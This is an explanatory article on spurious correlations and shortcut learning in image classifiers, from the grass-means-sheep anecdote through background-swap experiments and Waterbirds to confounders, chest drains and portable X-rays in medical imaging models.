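# Spurious correlation in medical image models: reading the background instead of the disease

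## The sheep on the hillside and how an image classifier learns

A diagnostic image model is a program that takes in a scan or photograph, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a guess about disease. To train it, developers supply many images, each labeled with the correct answer, such as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. Any feature of the input that helps predict the label is a cue. A cue can belong to the content, which is the part of the image that shows the disease, or to the context, which is everything else the model receives, such as the background, tubes, ink marks, the look of one hospital's scanner, or accompanying text. Researchers call a link between a cue and the label a spurious correlation if it holds in the training images, but not for the reason the developers intended, and may fail elsewhere.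 A model that relies on such a link can score well while the link holds and then fail on patients for whom it doesn't.

The usual illustration of spurious correlation comes from outside medicine. In March 2018, the optics researcher Janelle Shane published a post called *Do neural nets dream of electric sheep?* on her blog, AI Weirdness. She had sent landscape photographs to Microsoft Azure's computer vision service, which returns a caption and a list of tags for each picture. The service tagged one green, treeless scene "sheep", but Shane zoomed in and found none. A second photograph got the same tag; she knew there were sheep nearby, but none were in the frame. She reported that this happened with every landscape of this type.

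Then she reversed the test. Image recognisers labelled sheep indoors as cats, and sheep on a leash or in people's arms as dogs. They could also label sheep in water as birds or polar bears, sheep with orange paint on them as flowers, and goats in a tree as birds or possibly giraffes.

A model can label a sheep that is absent or miss one that is present. In a clinic, the first error sends a healthy person for treatment and the second sends a sick person home. A model that relies mostly on the green hillside to detect sheep can make both errors. But if grass is sufficient and not necessary for the model to output "sheep", it will make only the first error, labeling every empty meadow as sheep while still detecting a sheep in a kitchen.

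### How far the anecdote goes

Shane's explanation was that people had labelled the training images by hand, that many of those images contained sheep, and that the network had learned "treeless grassiness" as the meaning of the word. This is plausible, but she inferred it from the outputs alone, since she had no access to the training data. The only explanation her post gives for Azure's tendency to report giraffes is a "rumored" surplus of giraffes in the original dataset.

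Another possible explanation is that the background matters less, and a label that was frequent in training becomes the default for any hard picture. In a later interview, Penumbric's *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, Shane said an algorithm tends to answer "giraffe" when it has little to go on, because it has seen so many giraffes. A surplus of sheep in training could likewise help explain why a program reported sheep on an empty hillside. But sheep indoors were labeled as cats, so "sheep" can't have been the default for every hard picture. This objection is weakened by Shane's use of another captioning system, NeuralTalk2, for most of the Twitter thread in which she collected her examples, since the invented sheep and many of the missed ones probably came from different models.

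Shane's examples were also not a representative sample. She asked the public for odd pictures, and her request became the title of a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, *Does anyone have a picture of sheep in a really unusual place?* (Lexica, 2018). People sent what they thought would be funny, and nobody counted how often the software got a strange sheep right. One MetaFilter reader tried Azure on a painting of Jesus holding a lamb. It returned the caption "a man talking on a cell phone", with a confidence of 0.47, and no lamb appeared among the tags. Other readers retold an older story about a military system that was meant to find tanks but had learned to recognise the weather instead, until someone linked to a collection of sources which concludes that the story is a legend. Shane's account is better supported because it has pictures behind it, but only a handful.

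*ROME* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) later tested the Azure service more systematically by erasing objects from photographs, using software to fill the gaps, and comparing the captions before and after. Erasing an object should never add a new one to the caption, and the caption shouldn't mention a vase once every vase has been erased. The method produced 9,121 reports of caption errors from 226 original photographs across Azure and four research systems, and between 86% and 92% of the reports were correct. The total combines several kinds of mistake across all five systems, so it doesn't give an error rate for Azure or isolate the effect of background. It is still stronger evidence than a Twitter thread that the captioners are unreliable about which objects are present.

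Newer models still make the first error, which the literature calls object hallucination. *SpurLens* (2025) presents a tool that ranks the cues most likely to mislead models that handle both images and text. For the model LLaVA and the target "bird", the top cue was a feeder, and a picture of a feeder without a bird could bring out the false answer. Across two large image collections, the rate of invented objects was significantly higher when such cues were present. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024) traces errors of this kind to things that often occur together in training: if phones frequently accompany people in captions, a model may report a phone on finding a person. There is even a pastoral case in *YARD* (2026), where a baseline model correctly describes a flock on a grassy hillside and then adds people who aren't there. (That one is a single illustration, which the paper uses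 to show off its remedy.)

### How the example entered research

The post spread within days, helped by a magazine reprint, Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018). Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues later cited it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which gave the name "shortcut" to a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Citing Shane's post, they wrote that a network might label a lush, hilly landscape without any animal as a "herd of grazing sheep". They gave this example alongside a research finding about cows on beaches. Their argument doesn't depend on the sheep, and "might" is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

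By then Shane had written about a medical example herself. Her 2019 book, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, includes a skin-cancer detector that picked up on the rulers in clinical photographs, and in an interview with Gizmodo that year she attributed the case to researchers at Stanford. The introduction to a 2019 Science Friday radio interview, *For Better Or Weirder*, mentions both the grassy hill and the ruler. The claim about the rulers became stronger in retellings. Shane told Gizmodo that a lot of the training pictures had rulers in them. In the radio introduction tumours "always" have one, and in the New York Journal of Books review of her book only the cancer images do. Rulers that appear in many cancer photographs are a helpful cue, but if they appeared in all of them and nowhere else, a model could classify every photograph correctly without using the skin at all.

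### Training, and what a label leaves open

A neural network is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. As Geirhos and colleagues describe the process, training usually starts from random weights. The network receives an image and produces a prediction. A loss function compares the prediction with the label and expresses the mismatch as a single number, and an optimiser then changes the weights so that the number would be smaller next time. Standard training repeats this over the whole collection in order to make the average loss as small as possible, a policy known as empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. In symbols, it minimises

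(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f the network and ℓ the loss. Each image enters the sum whole, with one label. No term marks the region that the person who wrote "sheep" had in mind.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose a model has just two cues, wool and green. Wool counts +1 when present and −1 when absent; green counts +2 or −2, because a hillside fills more of the frame than a sheep does. The model multiplies each cue by its weight, adds the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability of "sheep", p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With cross-entropy, the most common loss for classification, each correction changes a weight by

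step size × (y − p) × value of the cue

where y is 1 for "sheep" and 0 for "no sheep". Both weights start at zero and the step size is 1.

The first training photograph shows a sheep on a hillside. The model gives p = 0.5, the label is 1, and the correction raises the weight on wool to 0.5 and the weight on green to 1. The second shows a city street with no sheep. The model gives p of about 0.08, the label is 0, and a small correction brings the wool and green weights to roughly 0.58 and 1.15. The model then classifies both photographs correctly, with p of about 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

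However, the model assigns a 0.85 probability of "sheep" to an empty hillside and only 0.15 to a sheep in a kitchen. Two correct labels and two ordinary corrections have produced both of Shane's errors. If green had counted the same as wool, the model would have assigned exactly 0.5 to both pictures, because the two training photographs do not separate the cues. To separate them, the model would need an image with only one of the cues, such as an empty hillside labelled "no sheep".

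Real networks have far more weights and build their own cues out of pixels, but their labels also don't specify which part of the image matters. If a radiologist reports "pneumothorax" and the X-ray shows both the edge of a collapsed lung and the tube doctors inserted to treat it, training adjusts the weights for any cue that helped raise the score, whether it came from the lung or the tube.

### Testing on held-out images

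Developers test a model on images they set aside before training, usually at random, because it could have memorised the images it trained on. This is an in-distribution test, meaning that the training and test images come from the same source and were collected by the same procedure. It can detect memorisation, but it can't detect that a model is answering "sheep" whenever it sees grass, because a random split puts sheep on grass in both sets and the model's answers remain correct. Detecting that rule requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses images that differ from the training data in some systematic way.

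A model can do much worse on images from a new source than on images from the collection it learned from. *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild* (Tran, He and colleagues, 2016) describes a captioning system from Microsoft Research, though it is unclear whether Shane tested a descendant of it. The system's caption-writing parts had learned from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. Human judges rated the basic system's captions "excellent" for 51.4% of a sample of other COCO images, but for only 23.9% of photographs from a separate collection and 15.1% of Instagram pictures. Many of the Instagram pictures had filters on them or were abstract designs, so the drop doesn't show reliance on backgrounds in particular. An out-of-distribution test can show that something the model needed has changed, but to find out which cue it was, the tester has to change one thing at a time.

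Medical studies report model performance in a few standard measures. Most models give each image a score, and someone chooses a threshold above which the score counts as "disease". Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. In the sheep example, missing a sheep lowers sensitivity, and reporting one that isn't there lowers specificity. The AUC (also called AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and anything below 0.5 is worse than guessing.

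Here are seven imaginary patients, with scores from a model that is supposed to detect collapsed lungs.

| Patient | Collapsed lung | Chest drain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | yes | 0.7 |
| C | yes | no | 0.4 |
| D | no (lung has re-expanded) | yes | 0.8 |
| E | no | no | 0.3 |
| F | no | no | 0.2 |
| G | no | no | 0.1 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the model flags A and B but misses C, so its sensitivity is 2 out of 3. It correctly leaves E, F and G unflagged but wrongly flags D, so its specificity is 3 out of 4. The AUC is the share of the 12 possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient in which the diseased patient scores higher. Patient A outscores all four healthy patients, and B and C each outscore three, so the AUC is 10 out of 12, or 0.83, which many readers would consider decent.

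The results differ when the patients are grouped by the drain column. A, B, E, F and G are aligned cases, in which the context cue agrees with the label. C and D are misaligned, because C has a collapsed lung without a drain and D has a drain beside a lung that has recovered. The AUC is 1 among the aligned patients but 0 between C and D, because the model gives the untreated lung half the score of the healed one.

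## Experiments that separate the animal from its background

Shane's photographs couldn't show which part of the picture Azure's captioning service had responded to, because an animal and its surroundings appear together in an ordinary photograph. From 2016 on, researchers found ways to separate the two. Some tested classifiers on familiar species in unfamiliar places, or cut animals out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Others built training sets with deliberately misleading backgrounds.

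### Cows on a beach and bobcats at a new site

Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018) opened *Recognition in Terra Incognita* with an example much like Shane's. They gave three photographs of cows to ClarifAI, a commercial tagging service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third, also taken by the sea, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Because three pictures are only anecdotal evidence, the rest of the paper tests the effect in a controlled experiment.

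Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. Camera traps are fixed in the wild and take a picture when they sense heat or motion, so each camera's background hardly changes between pictures and no photographer chooses the frame. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites. The species stayed the same, so the main differences at the new sites were the scenery, the camera and the light.

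The classifier misclassified 19.06% of the pictures from familiar sites and 41.04% of those from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

Cropping each picture to a box around the animal halved the gap in error between familiar and new sites, from 22 percentage points to 11. With cropped pictures, the error was 8.14% at familiar sites and more than twice that, 19.56%, at new ones. A box keeps some background around the animal, and a new site also brings new distances, angles and lighting. One failure in the paper was a bobcat in an unusual pose that the network labelled a raccoon. The experiment therefore measures how much the classifier depended on the site, which includes more than the background.

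Beery and colleagues also estimated that the classifier needed about 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at a new site as it did with 500 at a familiar one. The estimate is rough because the lines they fitted to get it follow the data loosely (average r² of 0.261).

### Cutting photographs apart

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated objects from their backgrounds in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They sorted some of the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect, fish and vehicle, and made several versions of each. In some versions they removed the object and kept the background, and in others they put the object on a background from a different picture.

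Networks trained on backgrounds alone correctly identified the missing object 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this success came from the rectangles Xiao and colleagues had used to cover the objects, because a rectangle's size is a clue to what was there. A network trained only on objects against black, which had no scenery to learn from, still scored about 23% on the background-only pictures.

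A background can help identify an object, but a network may not use it when the object is in plain view. To test whether networks do, Xiao and colleagues compared images of objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class (a dog where another dog had been) with images of objects pasted onto backgrounds from a random class. Both kinds of image have the same ragged edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them comes from the background's class.

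One standard network, a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes, scored 96.3% on the original photographs, 89.9% on same-class backgrounds and 75.6% on random ones. Cutting and pasting lowered accuracy by roughly 6 points, and the wrong background lowered it by another 14. The drop from the wrong background ranged from 13 to 22 points across all the networks trained on the nine classes, and from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on the whole of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training pictures explained the smaller drop, and found that neither explained much of it.

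For 87.5% of the objects in the paper, the researchers found at least one background that made the network assign the object to the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because it counts an object if even one background caused the error. The more accurate networks were better at predicting the class from the background alone, but they were also less affected by a mismatched background.

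### Correlations planted on purpose

In both of those studies, the networks learned correlations that happened to be in their training photographs. Other researchers added a correlation deliberately, so they knew which shortcut to look for.

The well-known example of a classifier mistaking a husky for a wolf comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice the problem. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like. Because the flaw was deliberate, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

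Twenty-seven graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten students said they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and only 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using, although the presence or absence of snow accounted for both mistakes. The students then saw the same pictures with the regions that had driven each prediction marked. Afterward, only 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

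Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, deliberately created a correlation on a larger scale. Their dataset, Waterbirds, places birds from one photograph collection on backgrounds from another. Each bird is labelled "waterbird" or "landbird", each background is water or land, and in most training pictures the two match. Label and background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

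A network with standard training averaged 97.3% accuracy, but when Sagawa and colleagues measured each of the four groups separately, its accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) repeated the comparison and identifies the failing group as waterbirds on land.

Average accuracy can stay high despite a failure like this because the group is so small. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training pictures, so a network that got them all wrong would lose only about 1.2 points on a test with the same proportions. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped the standard training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but accuracy in the worst group was 6.7%. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, alongside the average.

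*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) explains that the Waterbirds test set shows each type of bird equally often on land and on water, which gives enough mismatched cases to measure accuracy on them. Researchers then compute average accuracy by weighting the result for each of the four combinations of bird and background by its share of the training set. An average such as 97.3% therefore estimates accuracy on images where waterbirds rarely appear on land.

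Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either, because the fully trained network classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which it had apparently memorised.

Researchers still test new training methods on Waterbirds, though it has known flaws. Some of the original labels were wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a corrected version. When the same paper changed the mix of species in the minority group, one method's worst-group performance fell by about 34.7%. A good worst-group score may therefore partly reflect which birds are in the group.

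### Newer classifiers

Classifiers have improved a great deal since 2020, but they still use the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 1,137 backgrounds whose original objects they had removed. They ranked the pairings by how closely related the pasted object was to the removed one. In all 35 models they tested, accuracy fell as the two objects became less related, by 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairings to the most distant. Training on images paired with text did not remove the effect in CLIP, one of the models tested.

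Six representative models predicted the correct class 13.3% of the time on average when the picture contained no object, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes. When the object appeared on a plain background, their accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photograph. The models relied mainly on the object but also used the background.

Bersch and colleagues found the steady decline when they measured relatedness with image classifiers, but not when they used a measure based on word meanings. For some backgrounds, accuracy instead rose as the object became less related to the scene. This happened more often with human settings than with nature scenes.

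They also examined one of the models, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and combines information from them into one answer. In some of its errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the final answer was still wrong. More often, as the background became less related to the object, the patches contained little sign of the object even before the model combined them.

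### Models that answer questions about pictures

Azure's service wrote captions, and its successors are models that answer questions about a picture. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them by repainting part of a photograph. If the picture shows a person on skis, for example, they use image-generation software to replace the person with something that rarely appears near skis, such as a bear. They then ask the model whether the picture contains skis and whether it contains a bear. Before and after the change, they also ask about something absent that often accompanies people, such as a backpack.

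The benchmark has 757 original photographs, 1,387 altered ones and 9,709 questions. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, calculated from the accuracies that Xu and colleagues report. The column headings follow the skis example.

| Model | Reports absent backpack: before | after | Misses skis: before | after | Misses bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 18.9 | 17.8 | 9.1 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
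| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2 | 5.0 | 17.2 | 20.8 | 14.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8 | 14.6 | 9.0 | 14.4 | 7.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 21.9 | 19.1 | 10.2 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6 | 20.5 | 11.1 | 13.9 | 29.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.3 | 6.0 | 18.2 | 22.1 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4 | 1.9 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 7.5 | 20.9 | 24.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6 | 12.3 | 18.1 | 26.2 | 21.4 |

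The two columns for the skis give the clearest evidence, because the object and the question are the same before and after the skier was removed. Every model missed the skis more often after the removal, by 1.8 to 8.1 points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that repainting can damage neighbouring objects, so some of this increase may come from the editing.

The backpack columns correspond to Shane's empty hillside. If the person had triggered the false reports, they should have become rarer once the person was gone. They did for Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5, by 10.2 and 7.1 points. For the other seven models the change was less than 3 points, so most of their false reports had some other source. The rest of the scene may have triggered them, or the models may have tended to answer "yes".

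Xu and colleagues treat the last column as a sign of spurious correlation and suggest, partly on that basis, that newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL may be more susceptible than older ones, but this seems doubtful. Qwen2.5-VL missed 27.3% of the inserted objects, but it also missed 30.0% of ordinary objects in untouched photographs, and it hardly ever reported anything that wasn't there. A model biased toward answering "no" would produce the same numbers. Spurious correlation better explains the results for InternVL2.5, which missed 29.3% of the inserted objects and only 11.1% of the ordinary ones.

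A more direct test is to remove an object, keep the scene and ask the model whether the object is there. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this as part of a method named PURGE. When a mask hid the object, the untreated model wrongly answered "yes" 61.2% of the time. The shape of the hole might have revealed the object, but the rate was no lower (64.8%) when software filled the hole with plausible background. The rate was 56.0% for photographs that had never contained the object but showed things that usually accompany it. Retraining with PURGE lowered all three rates to between 12% and 23%.

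The paper covers three models of this kind, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, but gives a single rate for each type of picture rather than separate rates for each model. It also reports their scores on POPE, a standard set of questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Those scores imply that the models wrongly answer "yes" about 19 to 23% of the time when the absent object is picked at random. The rates above are much higher, which suggests that the scene accounts for a large share of the errors.

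The exact size of the effect is less certain because the untreated models seem to perform poorly. The PURGE paper reports 67.2% accuracy on POPE for LLaVA-1.6-7B, while Xu and colleagues report 87.1% for the closely related LLaVA-NEXT-8B. The two papers may have used different questions or settings, but another laboratory could well find a figure lower than 56 to 65%.

The paper also tests an early version of CLIP on Waterbirds. Before any training on that dataset, CLIP scored 90.8% on average and 44.9% in the worst group. It presumably learned to associate waterbirds with water from ordinary pictures and captions, since nobody had planted the correlation in its training data.

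These rates can't be assumed to hold for the leading models of late 2026. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the newest proprietary models in Causal-HalBench, are several generations old, and the question-answering models in the PURGE experiments have only 7 to 9 billion weights.

### How people compare

People use the background too, and Xiao and colleagues note that they may need it when the object is blurred or distorted. They thought their networks relied on it more than people do, because most ImageNet pictures contain an object that a person can recognise. This is plausible, since someone who sees a clearly cut-out dog on an underwater background will presumably still call it a dog. But they inferred this from what the pictures look like, and didn't measure how often human volunteers misidentified the composites.

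Camera-trap images are a harder case because some of the animals are so dark, distant or blurred that biologists can't identify them from a single frame. Instead, they look for a clearer frame in the same burst and follow the movement between frames. The extra frames also helped the classifier. When Beery and colleagues accepted its most confident answer from each burst, its error at new sites fell from 41.04% to 34.53%. They point out that nobody knows how well people can find the animals in single frames, so the networks can't be compared with people on the images where context is most useful.

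## What makes a correlation spurious, and when context is real evidence

A biologist who checks neighbouring frames to identify a dim animal is using context, and few people would call that a mistake. The experiments with cows and waterbirds measured how much classifiers use context, but did not show whether they should. That question is hard partly because researchers call a correlation "spurious" for several reasons, which can conflict.

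### Correlations, confounders and shortcuts

Two things are correlated if a change in one tends to coincide with a change in the other. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) use the word in this broad sense, for both weak and strong relationships. Some correlations are causal, such as the one between drought and poor harvests. Others arise by chance or because a third factor, called a confounder, influences both things. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal. A common test is to imagine an intervention that forces one thing to change. If the other would change as a result, the correlation is causal.

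For example, the moon's phase affects both the size of the tides and the brightness of the night, so tides and moonlight are correlated. Holding back the tide wouldn't darken the sky, so the correlation is spurious, and the moon's phase is the confounder.

A correlation is a property of the data, and a shortcut is a rule that a model has learned from it. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a particular model never learns to use. For example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers removed the link between shape and position, because it had learned to rely on position alone. A convolutional network,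 which searches for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, couldn't have learned this shortcut, even from the same pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the tests they pass. The table applies their scheme to the stars and moons.

| Type of rule | Example | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | New pictures, different layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a solution | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
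| Overfitting | Memorise each training picture | passes | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | Go by position | passes | passes | fails |
| Intended solution | Go by shape | passes | passes | passes |

An in-distribution test can't distinguish the shortcut from the intended solution here, just as it couldn't expose a model that labels grass as "sheep". An out-of-distribution test can, but only for the cue it changes. The stars in this example were larger than the moons, so a network could also have succeeded by counting white pixels. Exposing that rule would require varying the size of the shapes, not just their position.

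The training pictures alone don't determine whether shape or position is the right rule. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If the task were to sort the objects in the same pictures by position, shape would be the shortcut.

### Competing senses of "spurious"

Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that machine-learning researchers rarely apply the causal definition. Researchers instead call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it doesn't hold in new data, because a person wouldn't use it, or because using it does harm.

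The moonlight example shows how two of these senses differ from the statistical one. Moonlight doesn't cause tides, but a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well because the link is stable. Someone who cares only about performance on new data would have no reason to object to the model.

A correlation can also be stable and harmful. Minority groups receive a large share of online abuse, so a mention of such a group helps predict that a post is abusive. A moderation model that uses this cue will also flag harmless posts in which members of these groups describe themselves. A hiring model that copies prejudiced recruiters would be wrong because it uses the same cues they do.

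Stability is an incomplete standard for medicine, though it may seem the most practical one. As Bell and Wang point out, every correlation fails in some imaginable setting, so requiring cues to hold everywhere would make all of them spurious. Someone has to decide which hospitals and patients matter. Resemblance to human reasoning is also an uncertain guide. Doctors may reject a model that ignores features they consider important, but developers also hope models will notice things doctors miss.

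The causal definition fits diagnosis poorly because the visible signs of a disease are usually its effects. A chest drain is also an effect of a collapsed lung, since the collapse leads a doctor to insert one. The link is causal by the intervention test, yet the drain is a standard example of a shortcut. The link is a problem because it depends on a doctor's decision, which may not have been made yet.

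### How a cue and a disease become paired

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, recommend working out how a dataset came about before training on it. They describe three patterns that can link two variables, and all three occur in diagnostic imaging.

In the common-cause pattern, a confounder affects both the image and the frequency of the disease. For example, a hospital may have its own scanner and unusually sick patients. The look of that scanner's images then predicts disease across the whole dataset, but if the hospital is the only connection between the two, it does not predict disease among patients of the same hospital. The correlation no longer holds at a hospital with a different combination of scanner and patients.

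The disease leads to a diagnosis, the diagnosis leads to treatment, and the treatment leaves something visible in the image. Castro and colleagues call the middle of such a chain a mediator, and once it is fixed, the beginning has no further influence on the end. A detector would be most useful for patients whom doctors haven't yet diagnosed, but among these patients, those with a collapsed lung are therefore no more likely than the others to have a drain.

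The third pattern comes from how cases are selected. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin photographs whose labels come from biopsies. Doctors take a biopsy only if a lesion looks suspicious, so the collection doesn't represent skin lesions in general. Selection that depends only on the image doesn't change how a given image relates to its label, and selection that depends only on the label changes the prevalence. Selection that depends on both can create a new correlation.

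Suppose a clinic has photographs of 1,000 moles, 100 of them malignant, and half the photographs in each group are blurred, so blur is unrelated to cancer. When the clinic builds an archive, it keeps all 100 malignant cases because they are scarce, but discards the blurred photographs of benign moles. The archive now holds 50 blurred malignant moles, 50 sharp malignant ones and 450 sharp benign ones. Every blurred photograph shows a cancer, compared with one in ten of the sharp ones. A model trained on the archive could learn that blur means cancer, and it would then be wrong about nine in ten of the blurred photographs the clinic takes next year.

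Labels can introduce context. Developers sometimes take them from radiologists' written reports, and Castro and colleagues note that a radiologist may have based the conclusion partly on a blood test or another examination. A model can match such labels only as far as the image contains some trace of that outside evidence, so training may push it toward context even when developers have selected the cases well.

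### The argument against using context

The objection to context often goes unstated, but it can be set out in four steps:

1. The cue is not part of the disease.
2. A cue that is not part of the disease stops predicting it when medical practice changes.
3. The model will meet changed practice.
4. Therefore the model should not use the cue.

The argument works best for portable X-rays. Staff take these at the bedside when a patient is too ill to go to the X-ray room, so a portable X-ray's appearance can help a model predict pneumonia even though the machine is not part of the disease. If the hospital started taking all its X-rays at the bedside, perhaps to limit the spread of an infection, the portable look would no longer distinguish the sickest patients. When a model is sold to many hospitals, their X-ray practices will probably differ in ways like this.

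Even here the cue carries real information while the practice lasts, because somebody judged the patient too ill to move. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found that hip X-rays also contain signs of medical judgment. A network could predict from the image alone whether a doctor had ordered it as a priority, with an AUC of 0.79. If a fracture detector uses this information, its answer partly reflects the opinion of the doctor who requested the scan.

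An enlarged heart beside fluid in the lungs is harder to classify. A failing heart often enlarges, and pressure builds up behind it and pushes fluid into the lungs. Whether the enlarged heart counts as part of the disease depends on whether the label refers to the fluid or to heart failure. The link comes from the illness rather than from hospital routine, so a change in routine won't remove it.

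The link can still be weaker in a different group of patients. Injured lungs can fill with fluid while the heart remains normal, and a patient whose heart failure is under control may have a large heart and clear lungs. The way an X-ray is taken can also make the heart look larger. Staff usually take portable X-rays from the front, which leaves the heart farther from the detector and magnifies it. A model that measured heart size without correcting for this could wrongly predict heart failure in patients who were X-rayed in bed.

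A patient's age is not part of a hip fracture, but bones weaken with age in patients at every hospital, so age mostly remains a useful cue when practice changes. Castro and colleagues recommend age as an input in some cases. If a study combines sites whose patients differ in age, giving the model each patient's age along with the image can reduce the effect of that difference and make the model more reliable elsewhere.

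*No Fair Lunch* (2023) applies a stricter standard, under which a dataset is biased if using sensitive information about patients improves a model's performance on it. By that standard, a dataset in which older people have more fractures is biased even if the same is true everywhere. This may seem too strict for age, but it draws attention to the patients harmed when a model relies on age. A model that lowers its fracture score for every young patient will be right more often on average, but it will miss more young people with broken hips.

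A model may also use age less than expected. Badgeley and colleagues tested their fracture detector on a set in which patients with and without fractures were matched on age and sex. Its AUC was 0.76, close to the 0.78 it scored on the ordinary test set. The AUC fell to 0.67 when they also matched the patients on body mass index, pain and recent falls.

The risk that practice will differ from what it was in the training data depends on where a model is used. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients and retrains it often faces less risk than a company that sells one worldwide. However, Castro and colleagues point out that images from everyday use arrive without confirmed diagnoses, which makes a drop in performance difficult or impossible to measure. A hospital that expects its practice to remain stable may therefore not notice if that expectation is wrong.

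The conclusion also requires that the harm when the link breaks outweigh the benefit while it holds. This could be true of the portable X-ray but false of the enlarged heart. The argument better supports the weaker conclusion that a model should still be able to find the disease when the context suggests it is absent.

### The case for context

Doctors use a patient's symptoms as well as the image to make a diagnosis. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an opacity, a pale patch on a chest X-ray that could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. The image is the same in both cases, so a radiologist who ignored the cough would make worse diagnoses.

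*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies. Sixteen examined accuracy, and most of those found that clinical information improved it. In one study, eight radiologists read 109 X-rays with and without the patient's history, and the history raised their average AUC from 0.75 to 0.84. In another, readers looking for subtle limb injuries were right 72.3% of the time when the request gave only a general description such as "injured hand", and 80.3% when it gave the exact location of the pain.

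Two of the studies found no change in accuracy. One of them used 247 chest X-rays and looked at several conditions, including collapsed lung. The evidence is of moderate quality at best, with a median score of 4 out of 9 on the reviewers' checklist. Experience may also matter. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* (2022) found that experienced radiologists gained less from clinical information than a trainee did, but it compared only two experienced readers with one trainee.

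The history seems to help partly by directing the reader's attention. In a study of children's X-rays that Castillo and colleagues include, readers had an average accuracy score of 0.745 when they received the history before looking at the image, 0.693 when they received it afterward, and 0.675 when they didn't receive it. The difference between the last two was not significant. If the history worked only by making a disease more or less probable, it should have helped just as much afterward. This weakens the analogy with image models, because a network that detects a patient's age might raise its score without examining the bone more closely.

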